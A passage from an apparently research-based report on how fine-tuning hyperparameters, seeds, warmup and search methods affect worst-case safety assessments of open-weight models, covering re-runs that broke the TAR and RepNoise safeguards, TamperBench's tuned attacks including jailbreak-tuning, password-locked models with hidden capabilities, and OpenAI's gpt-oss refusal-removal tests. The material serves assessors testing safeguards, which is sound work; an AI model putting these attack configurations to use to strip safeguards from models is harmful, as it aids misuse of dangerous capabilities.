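The most reliable schedule allowed only about half as much total weight movement as a constant rate. The failed runs could therefore already move the weights far enough, and more steps or a higher rate would have been the wrong fix. The new schedule also needed no more computation than the 30-step warmup. Qi and colleagues changed the warmup and the decay together, so their results do not show how much each contributed, but the timing of the spike suggests that warmup mattered more.

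TAR's developers saw a related problem while designing the safeguard. With an earlier measure of the simulated attacker's failure, the protected model made the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, but the loss was low afterward. They switched to measuring uncertainty because it kept the loss high throughout the simulated attacks. The early spike that Qi and colleagues found suggests that the finished safeguard still relied partly on instability in the first steps of an attack.

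An assessor can look for this in her own training curves. If the loss jumps in the first few steps, she should repeat the run with a longer warmup before treating a low score as evidence about the model.

### Software and training method

Qi and colleagues also ran the attacks on TAR with the standard Hugging Face trainer. With the same hyperparameters, the attacks were generally more stable and more successful. A published list of hyperparameters therefore does not fully determine the strength of a test.

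They did not isolate the cause. One possible cause is gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size and which the Hugging Face trainer applies by default. An assessor who writes her own training program should first check it against a well-tested one on an ordinary model, because a fault that weakens training produces the same low score as a missing capability.

The LoRA attack used a rank of 16 and α = 32, with the same learning rate, schedule and batch size as the full-weight attack that had reached about 45%. It largely defeated TAR in both the original paper and the re-runs, even though its learning rate of 2e-5 is low for LoRA. LoRA's small first updates may have helped, much as a warmup would, but neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, a learning rate that would under-train an ordinary model can suit a model with an unstable starting point, and the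 assessor needs to tune again for each safeguard.

The choice of simulated attackers probably matters too. In the later version of the paper, all six attackers in TAR's biology training trained all the weights with a batch size of 64, no warmup, and a learning rate of 2e-5 or 4e-5. The attacks that most reliably defeated TAR differed from these six in method or schedule. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance to LoRA and unfamiliar learning rates varied, and that TAR was sensitive to the attacks simulated in training.

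Attacks that switched between harmless and restricted biology text partway through raised an early version of TAR's score to 58.7%. After the developers added one short simulated attack of this type to TAR's training, the same test attacks reached only 29.7%, and the average over all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

This improved the safeguard against those attacks, but it also meant that the attacks were no longer an independent test of it. An assessor who receives a list of failed attacks from a developer should ask which ones influenced the safeguard's design, and try configurations that did not.

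### Why the average understated the risk

TAR's main published result was an average over up to 28 attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology dataset with different hyperparameters, and the other eight used three other datasets. Only two used LoRA, so LoRA had little effect on the average even though it had clearly defeated the safeguard.

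Suppose that 26 attacks leave the model at 28% and two raise it to 65%. The average is

(26 × 28 + 2 × 65) / 28 = 30.6%,

which is close to the published 31.3%. An average near the guessing level is therefore compatible with a safeguard that two of the tested attacks have almost completely removed.

Weak attacks lower the average further. The later list of 26 biology attacks includes two at a learning rate of 2e-6, which over 500 steps could move a weight by at most 0.001, or 5% of a typical weight. Another four used the optimizers Adadelta or SGD, but the paper lists no learning rate above 4e-5 for any optimizer. Adadelta normally needs a rate close to 1. SGD multiplies the rate by the gradient, and a gradient with a total length of 1, spread over 8 billion weights, averages about 1e-5 per weight. At a rate of 4e-5, SGD would move a typical weight by about 4e-10 per step, compared with about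 4e-5 for Adam. TAR's large early gradients would make SGD's steps bigger, but all six attacks probably changed the model very little.

A useless configuration counts as much towards the average as a well-tuned attack. Adding one therefore lowers the average and makes the model look safer, but it cannot lower the maximum. Averaging over seeds has a similar effect, and Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case over several seeds.

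### RepNoise at three learning rates

RepNoise targets harmful requests in general. It trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise, which is meant to remove the information the model would need to answer them. The developers applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tuned the protected model on harmful question-and-answer pairs. They reported that the model still refused more than 90% of the test questions after training on up to 10,000 pairs.

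The developers' main results covered learning rates of 3e-5, 6e-5 and 8e-5, and they acknowledged that higher rates could break the safeguard. Each attack lasted one epoch with a batch size of four, or 250 steps for 1,000 pairs and 2,500 for 10,000. The original program did not shuffle the training data, and at test time it always chose the model's most likely next word. Repeating an attack would therefore have given essentially the same score, so the developers could not have noticed that other data orders gave different results.

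Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times. They scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1 with the same automatic classifier the developers used. At learning rates of 6e-5 and 8e-5, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the unprotected model after the same fine-tuning. They did not report this for 3e-5. With the original program, an assessor who tried only the lowest rate could therefore have reached a different conclusion from one who tried all three, even though the highest rate was less than three times the lowest.

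The standard trainer again made the attacks more successful and consistent, and the protected model became about as harmful as the unprotected one. But this comparison changed more than the trainer. The original program computed the loss on every token, including the question and the padding (filler that makes all texts in a batch the same length), while the new one computed it only on the answer. If a text had 30 tokens of question, 50 of answer and 170 of padding, only a fifth of the original loss would come from the answer. Qi and colleagues also sampled the answers at random instead of always taking the most likely word. Their results show that such details matter, but not which one mattered most.

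The original test was also flawed because 75.3% of its questions appeared in the data used to train and attack the safeguard. Qi and colleagues therefore built separate sets, with 4,986 examples for the attack and 699 questions for the test. The protected and unprotected models still showed no significant difference after fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues had independently found RepNoise to be weak. They fine-tuned several protected models on 541 harmful conversations for ten epochs, using five configurations, and then tried to get harmful answers with adversarial prompts. The prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time on the RepNoise model and 72.5% of the time on a Llama 3 model with only ordinary refusal training. The comparison is rough because the two started from different base models, but like the re-runs, it showed little protection after fine-tuning.

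Both safeguards also failed when the training data contained nothing they were meant to suppress. RepNoise lost much of its effect after training on just 100 harmless examples, repeated for 25 epochs. TAR largely failed after training on biology text that its developers had chosen as safe to keep. As with the encyclopedia control in *Deep Ignorance*, recovery on unrelated text suggests that the model had the knowledge all along. A short training run on harmless data is therefore an easy way for an assessor to check whether a low score reflects suppression.

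### Developers' claims and outside tests

Other research on safeguards shows the same pattern. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report that their safeguards resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while the best methods withstand several hundred steps in outside tests.

Part of this difference could arise because some results are reported in examples and others in steps. Training on 10,000 examples takes 2,500 steps with a batch size of 4, but only 157 with a batch size of 64. A developer who reports resistance to 10,000 examples and an outsider who breaks the safeguard after 300 steps may therefore not disagree. Units cannot explain the results for TAR, though, because the re-runs used the same batch sizes and number of steps as the original attacks.

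Casper and colleagues summarise earlier work, including the re-runs of TAR and RepNoise, so their comparison is not separate evidence about those two safeguards. It still carries some weight as a shared judgement, because their co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, a senior author on the TAR paper, and Peter Henderson, who co-wrote the re-evaluation.

One likely reason for the difference is that outsiders can study a finished safeguard and design an attack for it. Qi and colleagues noticed the spike in TAR's loss curves and chose a schedule to avoid it. A fixed list of configurations, however long, may not include one that works against a particular model. An assessor who never examines her failed runs could use most of her budget on attacks that all fail for the same reason.

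Casper and colleagues note that safeguards that withstand a lot of fine-tuning also tend to damage general knowledge and fluency. With TAR, the model's score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming problems. Some of the low biology scores may therefore come from general damage, as Dahlgren and Muhamed's results for TAR also suggested.

Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet has a general understanding of which attack configurations are needed to test a model's safety and which are redundant. An assessor therefore cannot be sure she has included all the necessary ones.

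### Models with a known ceiling

The unprotected model's score is only an approximate ceiling for TAR and RepNoise, because the safeguards may have destroyed some knowledge and the attacks may have added some. Greenblatt and Roger's password-locked models provide a cleaner test. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so a researcher can fine-tune the model without the password and see how close it gets to that score.

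A few good demonstrations often restored a password-locked model's full performance, and reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations. So when training has hidden a capability only lightly, even a modest fine-tuning run may recover all or nearly all of it. This is encouraging for assessors, but it also means that unlocking a password-locked model is a fairly easy test for a fine-tuning method to pass.

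*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by hiding capabilities with a method based on circuit breaking. Careful prompting could still bring out the hidden capability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could do so on a programming task. An assessor who had tried her methods only on multiple-choice questions might have concluded that fine-tuning was unnecessary.

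Prompting also recovered much of the hidden capability in the first released version of TAR. The model scored at chance on biology questions when the scoring program compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read the full answers, the score rose above 45% without any fine-tuning. Adding only the marker that normally opens a text raised it from 24.0% to 39.8%. The developers traced this weakness to restricted biology text in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and the corrected version did not have the weakness. An assessor who fine-tuned the first version without trying other prompts could easily have blamed the hyperparameters for a problem with the prompt.

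She can also use a known ceiling to check her own settings. She could lock a harmless skill, such as solving a certain type of mathematics problem, in a copy of the model she is testing, and then try to recover it with her planned configuration. If the score stays well below the ceiling, the configuration or the data is too weak, and a low score on the dangerous domain would be little evidence that the model lacks the capability. If the skill comes back, she has ruled out only gross failures, because learning something new may take a higher learning rate or a much longer run than recovering a locked skill.

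### Limits of this evidence

The results for TAR and RepNoise show that a fine-tuning test with plausible settings can miss most of a capability the model has, but they are a poor guide to how much an ordinary assessment would miss.

Small changes in seed or warmup had large effects partly because the developers had deliberately made these models hard to fine-tune. TAR's second stage searches for weights from which typical fine-tuning runs fail. Most released models have had no such training. In the prompt-safety experiments by Alderete and colleagues, for example, the seed mattered little once the learning rate was suitable. An ordinary model's sensitivity to these settings is likely to fall between the two cases, and probably closer to the second if the assessor has tuned the learning rate.

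The experiments also restored knowledge or behaviour that the models had before. The unprotected Llama 3 model could already answer about 70% of the biology questions, so the attacks only had to make that knowledge usable again. Assessors of frontier models usually want to know whether training can raise a model above its current level. That tends to require longer training, so weak settings could cause a larger shortfall than in these experiments. The shortfall could also be smaller, because a model without a safeguard should be easier to train, and because a lack of good data may limit the score more than poor hyperparameters do.

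*Deep Ignorance* comes closest to testing whether weak settings hide capability, because its filtered models had never learned the relevant biology and an unfiltered model trained in the same way provides a rough ceiling for their performance. The filtered models stayed below that ceiling after the paper's attacks, but every attack used the same learning rate, so nobody knows how much of the gap better hyperparameters would have closed.

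The two re-evaluations are also limited by model size, because TAR and RepNoise protected models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest open-weight models. Larger models may be less sensitive to the seed, as they were in some of the experiments on repeated runs, but they are more expensive to train, so assessors are likely to try fewer configurations on them. Lower sensitivity would reduce the underestimate and a smaller search would increase it, and neither re-evaluation shows which effect is larger.

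Finally, most of the TAR results come from multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly once it recognises the right option. The same settings may affect performance on long practical tasks differently. To measure the shortfall directly, researchers would have to train a large, ordinary model on a harmless but unfamiliar skill, once with a quick configuration and once with a thorough hyperparameter search, and compare the two scores.

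## Searching over settings and how many trials it takes

An assessor who does not want to rely on just one configuration can run a tuning search. The search method determines which configurations she tries, and so how likely she is to find a good one before her computing budget runs out.

### Grid search and random search

In a grid search, the assessor lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. With five learning rates, three training lengths, three LoRA ranks and two batch sizes, she needs 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 trials. A sixth learning rate would add 18 more, and another hyperparameter with three values would triple the total.

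Those 90 trials use only five learning rates. If rank and batch size hardly affect the score, most of the trials repeat nearly the same experiment. If the best learning rate lies between two values on her list, none of the 90 trials will test it.

In a random search, the assessor sets a lower and an upper limit for each hyperparameter instead of listing values. In each trial, she draws a random value for each hyperparameter, trains the model with that configuration and scores it on the validation set. She runs trials until the budget runs out. With 90 trials, she tests 90 different learning rates using the same compute as the grid. *Show Your Work* cites earlier research in which random search did better than a grid for most search spaces.

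The assessor also has to choose a scale for each range. If she draws learning rates evenly between 1e-6 and 1e-3, about 90% will be above 1e-4, so she will rarely test the lower rates. On a log scale, she draws the exponent evenly between −6 and −3, so each factor of ten gets about a third of the trials.

In a typical example from *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, a successor to BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They sampled the learning rate on a log scale from 1e-6 to 1e-3. They sampled four other settings on linear scales: the number of epochs from 1 to 4, the batch size from 16 to 64, the dropout rate from 0 to 0.3, and the length of warmup from 0 to 60% of the first epoch. They ran 48 trials, but the model usually reached high accuracy within the first two to six.

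### Bayesian optimization

Random search ignores its own results. After 30 trials have shown that learning rates below 1e-5 do nothing, it still spends a third of its trials there. Bayesian optimization uses the finished trials to choose the next one:

1. The program runs a few random trials.
2. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score of untried configurations and how uncertain each prediction is.
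3. It picks a configuration that has a high predicted score, or a prediction so uncertain that the true score could be high.
4. It trains and scores that configuration, updates the statistical model and returns to step 3.

One common version sorts the finished trials into a good group and the rest. It then looks for a configuration x with a high value of

(how common x is in the good group) / (how common x is in the rest).

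Suppose the best three of 12 trials had learning rates between 5e-5 and 2e-4, while the other nine were spread over the whole range from 1e-6 to 1e-3. The next trial will probably fall between 5e-5 and 2e-4, where random search would draw only a fifth of the time.

Bayesian optimization usually saves trials, but it has to wait for results before it can use them, whereas random trials can all run at once. *Show Your Work* adds that adaptive methods are generally harder to reproduce. Manual search, in which a researcher uses experience to adjust the settings after each run, is the least reproducible because two researchers will make different choices. An unlucky seed early on can also make a good region look poor and steer an adaptive search away from it.

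Researchers have also tried to reduce the compute each trial needs. *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search* (2026) uses a language model to give the search knowledge about LoRA, and estimates each configuration's score by training on only part of the data. It reports better results than existing search methods with less compute. Training on less data usually means a shorter run, which favours higher learning rates, so an assessor who does this should retry some lower rates on the full dataset.

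### Stopping poor trials early

A search takes a lot of compute when each run is long. One of the *Deep Ignorance* attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, so 40 trials of that length would take about 1,360 chip-hours. An assessor can use less by stopping trials that start badly.

Successive halving, despite its name, can keep any fixed share of the trials at each stage. Suppose the assessor starts 27 configurations and trains each for 100 steps. She continues the best nine to 300 steps, the best three of those to 900, and the single best to 2,700. The total is

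27 × 100 + 9 × 200 + 3 × 600 + 1 × 1,800 = 8,100 steps,

the same as three full runs. Training all 27 to the end would take 72,900 steps.

The best configuration may be cut because it starts slowly. Low learning rates and long warmups need more steps to produce good results, so early cuts favour high learning rates and short warmups. Hyperband, a popular extension, reduces this risk by running several such contests, some with many configurations and early cuts, others with fewer configurations and later cuts. The assessor can also run a few rejected trials to the end to check whether the early ranking was reliable.

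### The chance of finding a good configuration

For random search, there is a simple formula for how many trials the assessor needs. Rank all the configurations in the search space by score, and let q be the share that she would count as good, such as the best 5%. One random trial misses that share with probability 1 − q. As with repeated seeds, n independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one lands in it is

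1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Trials | Best 10% | Best 5% | Best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 40 | 99% | 87% | 33% |
| 60 | over 99% | 95% | 45% |

For a 95% chance that at least one trial lands in the best fraction q of a search space, random search needs about 3/q trials, which is about 60 for the best 5% and 300 for the best 1%. These numbers stay the same however many hyperparameters are searched, whereas a grid needs several times as many trials for each hyperparameter added.

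The formula does not apply to Bayesian optimization, because each trial there depends on the earlier ones. An adaptive search should do better than the table when it works well, but misleading results from earlier trials can make it do worse.

### Limits of the coverage formula

The best 5% of a search space may contain no good configuration if the assessor set the wrong limits. Sixty trials with LoRA learning rates between 1e-6 and 1e-4 would have a 95% chance of reaching the best 5% of that space, but none would test 1e-3, the best LoRA rate that O'Neill and colleagues found. If the best trials cluster at one end of a range, the assessor should extend the range and search again.

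Very wide limits require more trials, however. If an evaluator widens the range of learning rates from two factors of ten to four, the good rates make up half as large a share of it, and she needs about twice as many trials for the same chance of hitting them. The number of trials therefore means little without the limits. *Show Your Work* reports that, of fifty papers checked from a 2018 language-processing conference, 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the limits.

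The best 5% may also be a good deal weaker than the very best. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, offer a way to estimate how much weaker. Near the best configuration, the score is like the top of a smooth hill, where it falls with the square of the distance from the peak. Configurations within g points of the best score lie within a distance proportional to √g in each direction that matters. If d hyperparameters matter, the share of the space they occupy is proportional to (√g)ᵈ. Turning this around gives

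g = G × q^(2/d),

where G is the gap between the best and the worst configuration if the same shape held over the whole space. With G = 20 points, the weakest configuration in the best 5% or 1% would fall short of the best score by:

| Hyperparameters that matter | Weakest of the best 5% | Weakest of the best 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 4 | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 6 | 7.4 points | 4.3 points |

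Reaching the best 5% of configurations is nearly as good as finding the best one if only the learning rate and the training length matter. But with six settings that matter, a search that only just reaches the best 5% could leave a model seven points below the best score it can achieve, enough to keep it under a risk threshold.

To test the theory, Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 random configurations for each of three tasks: fine-tuning DeBERTaV3, pretraining a small language model and training an image classifier. The predicted shape, with an allowance for seed noise, fitted the best 57% of configurations for fine-tuning and the best 34% and 44% for the other two tasks. These models are much smaller than those an assessor usually tests, and none had a safeguard designed to disrupt training, so the shape may not hold for a model like the one protected by TAR.

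The formula gives only the chance that a search tries a good configuration. The assessor still has to identify it, and noisy validation scores can make a weaker configuration look best. The noise also inflates the winner's score, as it does when an assessor picks the best of several seeds.

### The curve of expected best scores

An assessor can use the trials she has already run to see how much the later ones added. The method from *Show Your Work* for estimating the best of several seeds works equally well for random configurations. For each observed score v, it estimates the chance that v would be the best of n trials, then averages:

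expected best of n = Σ v × [P(score ≤ v)ⁿ − P(score < v)ⁿ].

Suppose ten random trials scored 27%, 35%, 44%, 50%, 52%, 55%, 58%, 60%, 62% and 66% on the validation set. The version of the estimate that never counts the same trial twice gives:

| Trials | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9% |
| 2 | 58.1% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 8 | 65.2% |
| 10 | 66.0% |

With a threshold of 60%, an assessor who could run only two trials would on average report a score below the threshold, while one who could run five would on average report a score above it.

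The ranking of two models can also change with the number of trials. *Show Your Work* compared a simple statistical classifier with a neural network at judging the sentiment of film reviews, using 50 random trials for each. The classifier had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network was better with more. An assessor who compares a new model with an older one should therefore give both the same search, since the new model could look less capable only because it is harder to tune.

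The curve can also reveal undisclosed tuning. The same paper estimated how many random trials would be needed to match other researchers' published results. For four models on a science-question dataset, the estimates ranged from 2 to 20 trials. For a well-known reading-comprehension model, the estimate was 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics chip, although the original paper had reported no search.

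It is easy to read too much into a curve that levels off. In the version used for the table, the curve always ends at the best observed score, and the rise from the second-last point to the last is

(best score − second-best score) / number of trials.

In the example, this is (66 − 62) / 10 = 0.4 points. After 50 trials with the same two top scores, it would be 0.08 points, and the curve would look flat. A single trial that scores well above all the others suggests that the good region is small and that the assessor may not have found its peak, but the curve hardly shows this.

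Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, tested the usual way to put error bars on the curve, which is to resample the observed trials. In their simulated searches of 50 trials, the 95% intervals for the expected best score of 20 trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Resampling can never produce a score higher than the best one observed, so it cannot account for the chance that a better configuration exists.

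Lourie and colleagues developed error bars that do achieve their stated confidence level. With these, an assessor needs about 6.25 × k trials to put an upper limit, at 80% confidence, on the typical best result of k trials. Running 40 trials therefore lets her put a limit only on what a search of about six trials would typically find. She would need about 250 trials to do the same for an attacker who runs 40.

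Their later theory can extrapolate further from the same data because it assumes a shape for the best scores. From 48 trials, it gave useful limits beyond 48 trials in all three test cases, while the method without that assumption gave no upper limit after eight trials. But the assessor has to judge by eye where the shape begins to fit, and the limits are reliable only if the assumption is. Neither method can account for configurations outside the search space.

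### A 40-trial search on 21 models

*TamperBench* applies a tuning search to safeguards on a larger scale than the studies described so far. It covers 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added safeguards, including TAR.

The benchmark runs nine attacks on each model. Two fine-tune it on harmful questions and answers, one with full-weight training and one with LoRA. Two do the same with harmless text, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. One uses harmful data in French. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a request has a certain framing. The last alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

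For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the researchers ran 40 trials with Optuna, a program for Bayesian optimization. They did not tune the attack on internal representations, because one run of it costs seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning run. The search therefore took 21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 trials. The ranges were the same throughout:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1e-6 to 1e-3, on a log scale |
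| Maximum steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Schedule | constant or cosine |
| Prompt format | three options |
| LoRA rank | 8, 16, 32 or 64, with α = 2r |
| Batch size | 16 in every trial |

Even without the learning rate, the LoRA settings can combine in 6 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 144 ways, so 40 trials cannot test every combination. The search works only if many combinations score about the same or the program quickly finds which settings matter.

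*TamperBench* lists one epoch for every run, and with 1,350 examples in batches of 16, an epoch ends after 85 steps. In the standard Hugging Face trainer, a maximum number of steps overrides the number of epochs, so 1,024 steps would go through the data about 12 times. Anyone who reproduces the search with other software should check that it does the same, because otherwise the four longest settings would all stop after 85 steps.

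The benchmark measures harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader. The grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. After the strongest attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added safeguard scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

Full-weight training and LoRA on harmful data averaged 0.82 and 0.81 across the models. That agrees with earlier evidence that the two methods perform about equally on small datasets once both have suitable learning rates. One form of jailbreak-tuning averaged slightly higher, at 0.84, and was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models.

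The team also ran shorter searches of 30 trials on two larger models, using LoRA and 64 harmful examples. Larger size gave no protection in these two cases. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

The model's maximum was about 0.12 lower with TAR than without it. The search space may partly explain this gap, because the listed ranges do not include warmup, the setting that seemed to matter most when Qi and colleagues attacked TAR. Their result concerned biology questions rather than refusals, so warmup might matter less here, but running more trials within the same ranges could not have tested that.

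The attacks only restored suppressed behaviour, so the results do not show that 40 trials are enough to find out how much new skill a model could learn.

### Why the most harmful trial is not always the right one

Of the 40 trials for each attack, *TamperBench* first discards those in which the model lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. It then picks the most harmful remaining model, as measured by StrongREJECT score.

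Under the rule, a run counted only if it left Qwen3-8B with an MMLU-Pro score of at least 53%, compared with 59% before any attack. When the team dropped the rule and chose the full-weight run with the highest harmfulness, the model scored only 18%, so the run had removed most of its general ability along with its refusals. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers that sound specific and convincing, and a model can sound convincing while being wrong. Such a model would be little use to an attacker.

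An assessor needs a rule like this when her main score measures willingness to answer. If the score measures correct answers to biology questions, a badly damaged model will score poorly anyway. Discarding trials could then hide danger, because an attacker who wants help with one narrow subject may not mind if the model gets worse at history and law.

The 10% limit is a matter of judgement. When the team relaxed it to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. The measured loss is also noisy, because the team used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that starts at 45%, a 10% loss is 4.5 points, and the 95% interval around a single score is about four points either way. Using the same questions before and after training reduces the noise, but a few trials probably still fell on the wrong side of the limit by chance.

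MMLU-Pro scores also reflect some abilities better than others. In the 28 cases where the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and one coding test usually fell by at least 10% too. But changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, did not correlate with changes in MMLU-Pro scores, so an assessor worried about biology should test it directly.

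### What tuning added

*TamperBench* shows that a 40-trial hyperparameter search can break the safeguards of every model tested. It does not compare these tuned attacks with the same attacks at default settings, so it does not show how many models' safeguards would have survived a single default run, and it gives no direct measure of under-tuning.

It does compare default with tuned hyperparameters for two of the safeguards. The team weakened the LoRA attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of its data harmful, then tuned each safeguard's hyperparameters against the strongest version of this weak attack. For Booster, a safeguard that trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning has less effect, tuning lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, which had its own 40-trial search, harmfulness was still 0.82 or higher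 with every version of both safeguards. An assessor who had run only the weak attack could have reported a nearly perfect safeguard. Comparing the two attacks does not measure the effect of tuning an attack either, because the team tuned both and gave them different data and step limits.

### When a larger search stops helping

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that trying 20 random configurations out of 96 achieved on average 60% of the full search's success, although the configurations were for a method other than fine-tuning.

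*TamperBench* gives some evidence on the effect of widening a search. The team ran three versions of a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 70 trials each. The first used 64 harmful examples and AdamW, a variant of Adam, and its best trials scored around 0.63. The second also let the search choose SGD or AdaFactor, but it found nothing stronger, and its best trials still used AdamW. The third used 3,000 examples, and its best trials reached about 0.7 with a similar loss of general ability.

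Adding optimizers probably made the search less efficient, because trials of poor optimizers left fewer trials for tuning the learning rate. But the experiment may be unfair to SGD, which usually needs a much higher learning rate than Adam. If the search used the same range for both, it didn't test SGD properly, and the result would reflect the choice of range more than the quality of the optimizer.

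The gain from more data, about 0.07, is modest for a dataset 47 times as large, but it is larger than the gain from a wider choice of optimizers with the same number of trials. Data is likely to matter more when an assessor wants to teach a model a new skill. Once her search stops finding better scores, improving the data may be a better use of her budget than another 40 trials.

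## What published worst-case assessments disclose about their tuning

*TamperBench* lists its search ranges and number of trials, so a reader can judge how thorough the search was. OpenAI disclosed much less about the fine-tuning tests it ran before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, although the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### How OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss

OpenAI holds that developers should test a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could modify an open-weight model, including fine-tuning. For gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, it simulated an attacker with technical expertise, strong reinforcement-learning software and the ability to collect training data in a dangerous domain. Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI team that ran the tests, assume that this attacker has a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars but could not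 build a comparable model from scratch.

Such a budget is enough for an extensive tuning search. At an assumed price of $2 per hour for an H100, the type of chip OpenAI used to train the model, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, almost a quarter of the 2.1 million that the original training took. An attacker who ran 40 trials could spend 12,500 chip-hours on each. Wallace and colleagues do not say how much computing their own runs used.

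They first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding answers to unsafe requests with reinforcement learning. With "mild hyperparameter tuning", refusals fell to nearly zero while general scores, such as GPQA, held up. The paper does not mention hyperparameter tuning anywhere else. Mild tuning was probably enough here because refusals are easy to remove. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), researchers undid the safeguards of the smaller gpt-oss-20b with as few as 70 steps of LoRA. Adding skill in biology or cybersecurity is harder, and the worst-case paper does not describe any tuning for that part.

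For biology, the team continued the reinforcement learning with expert data and a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges of high-school, college and unclassified difficulty. In these challenges, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The team used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, as a validation set to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. This avoids choosing a checkpoint by its test score. The paper describes no validation set for biology, so a reader cannot tell how the team chose the biology checkpoint.

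### Results against o3 and other open models

OpenAI tested whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss to "High" capability, a level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model at this level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so it used o3 for comparison.

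On the internal biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on tacit laboratory knowledge and below it on everything else. The team also ran four outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On these, the model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

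Cybersecurity training raised scores on the professional challenges slightly, but within the margin of error, and the trained model scored three points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card. No model completed an attack without help in any of the five simulated computer networks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain.

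The model card says the biology tests were designed to find the upper bound of the model's capabilities, but calls the cybersecurity scores likely lower bounds. The biology scores are also likely lower bounds, because in both cases the team could try only some of the configurations available to an attacker.

### What the gpt-oss paper leaves out

Wallace and colleagues do not report the learning rate, the number of training runs, the random seeds or the size of any hyperparameter search. They also do not say whether they trained all the weights or only adapters. For biology, they mention a single main run and some "initial experiments", but do not say how many of these there were or what changed between them.

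Without the learning rate, a reader cannot check whether the flat cybersecurity result came from a run that barely changed the weights. Repeated runs with different seeds would also be needed to tell whether a three-point difference from o3 is larger than the variation between seeds.

The team does plot one biology score over the course of training, which helps a reader judge whether the run was long enough. But the model mostly refused to answer that test at first, so part of the rise shows only that it stopped refusing. A similar curve for finding mistakes in protocols, where the model remained below expert level, would be more useful.

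The published error bars reflect chance variation between one trained model's attempts, not differences between training runs. For the capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI let each model make 16 attempts and reported the share of challenges that it would solve at least once in 12. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a challenge has a 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12. OpenAI calculated the error bars by resampling the 16 attempts. They run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which is a 90% interval, although the paper labels it 95%.

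Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They give no comparable estimate of what more training runs would achieve.

They published only a high-level account of the method to avoid helping attackers, and considered the remaining risk acceptable. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold training data, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of trials, the number of seeds and the spread of scores. Those details show how thorough a search was and give an attacker little help.

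OpenAI still probably avoided the worst tuning mistakes. It used the software it trains its own reasoning models with, so its staff would have known from experience which settings tend to work. A failed run by such a team is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than a failed run by an outsider using default settings, but readers have to trust that the tuning was good.

### Supervised fine-tuning on cybersecurity tasks

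The paper reports that supervised fine-tuning was "minimally effective" for cybersecurity. The team trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions by an internal precursor of o3, both as written and after gpt-oss had reworded them to be more like its own writing. Neither version improved the score.

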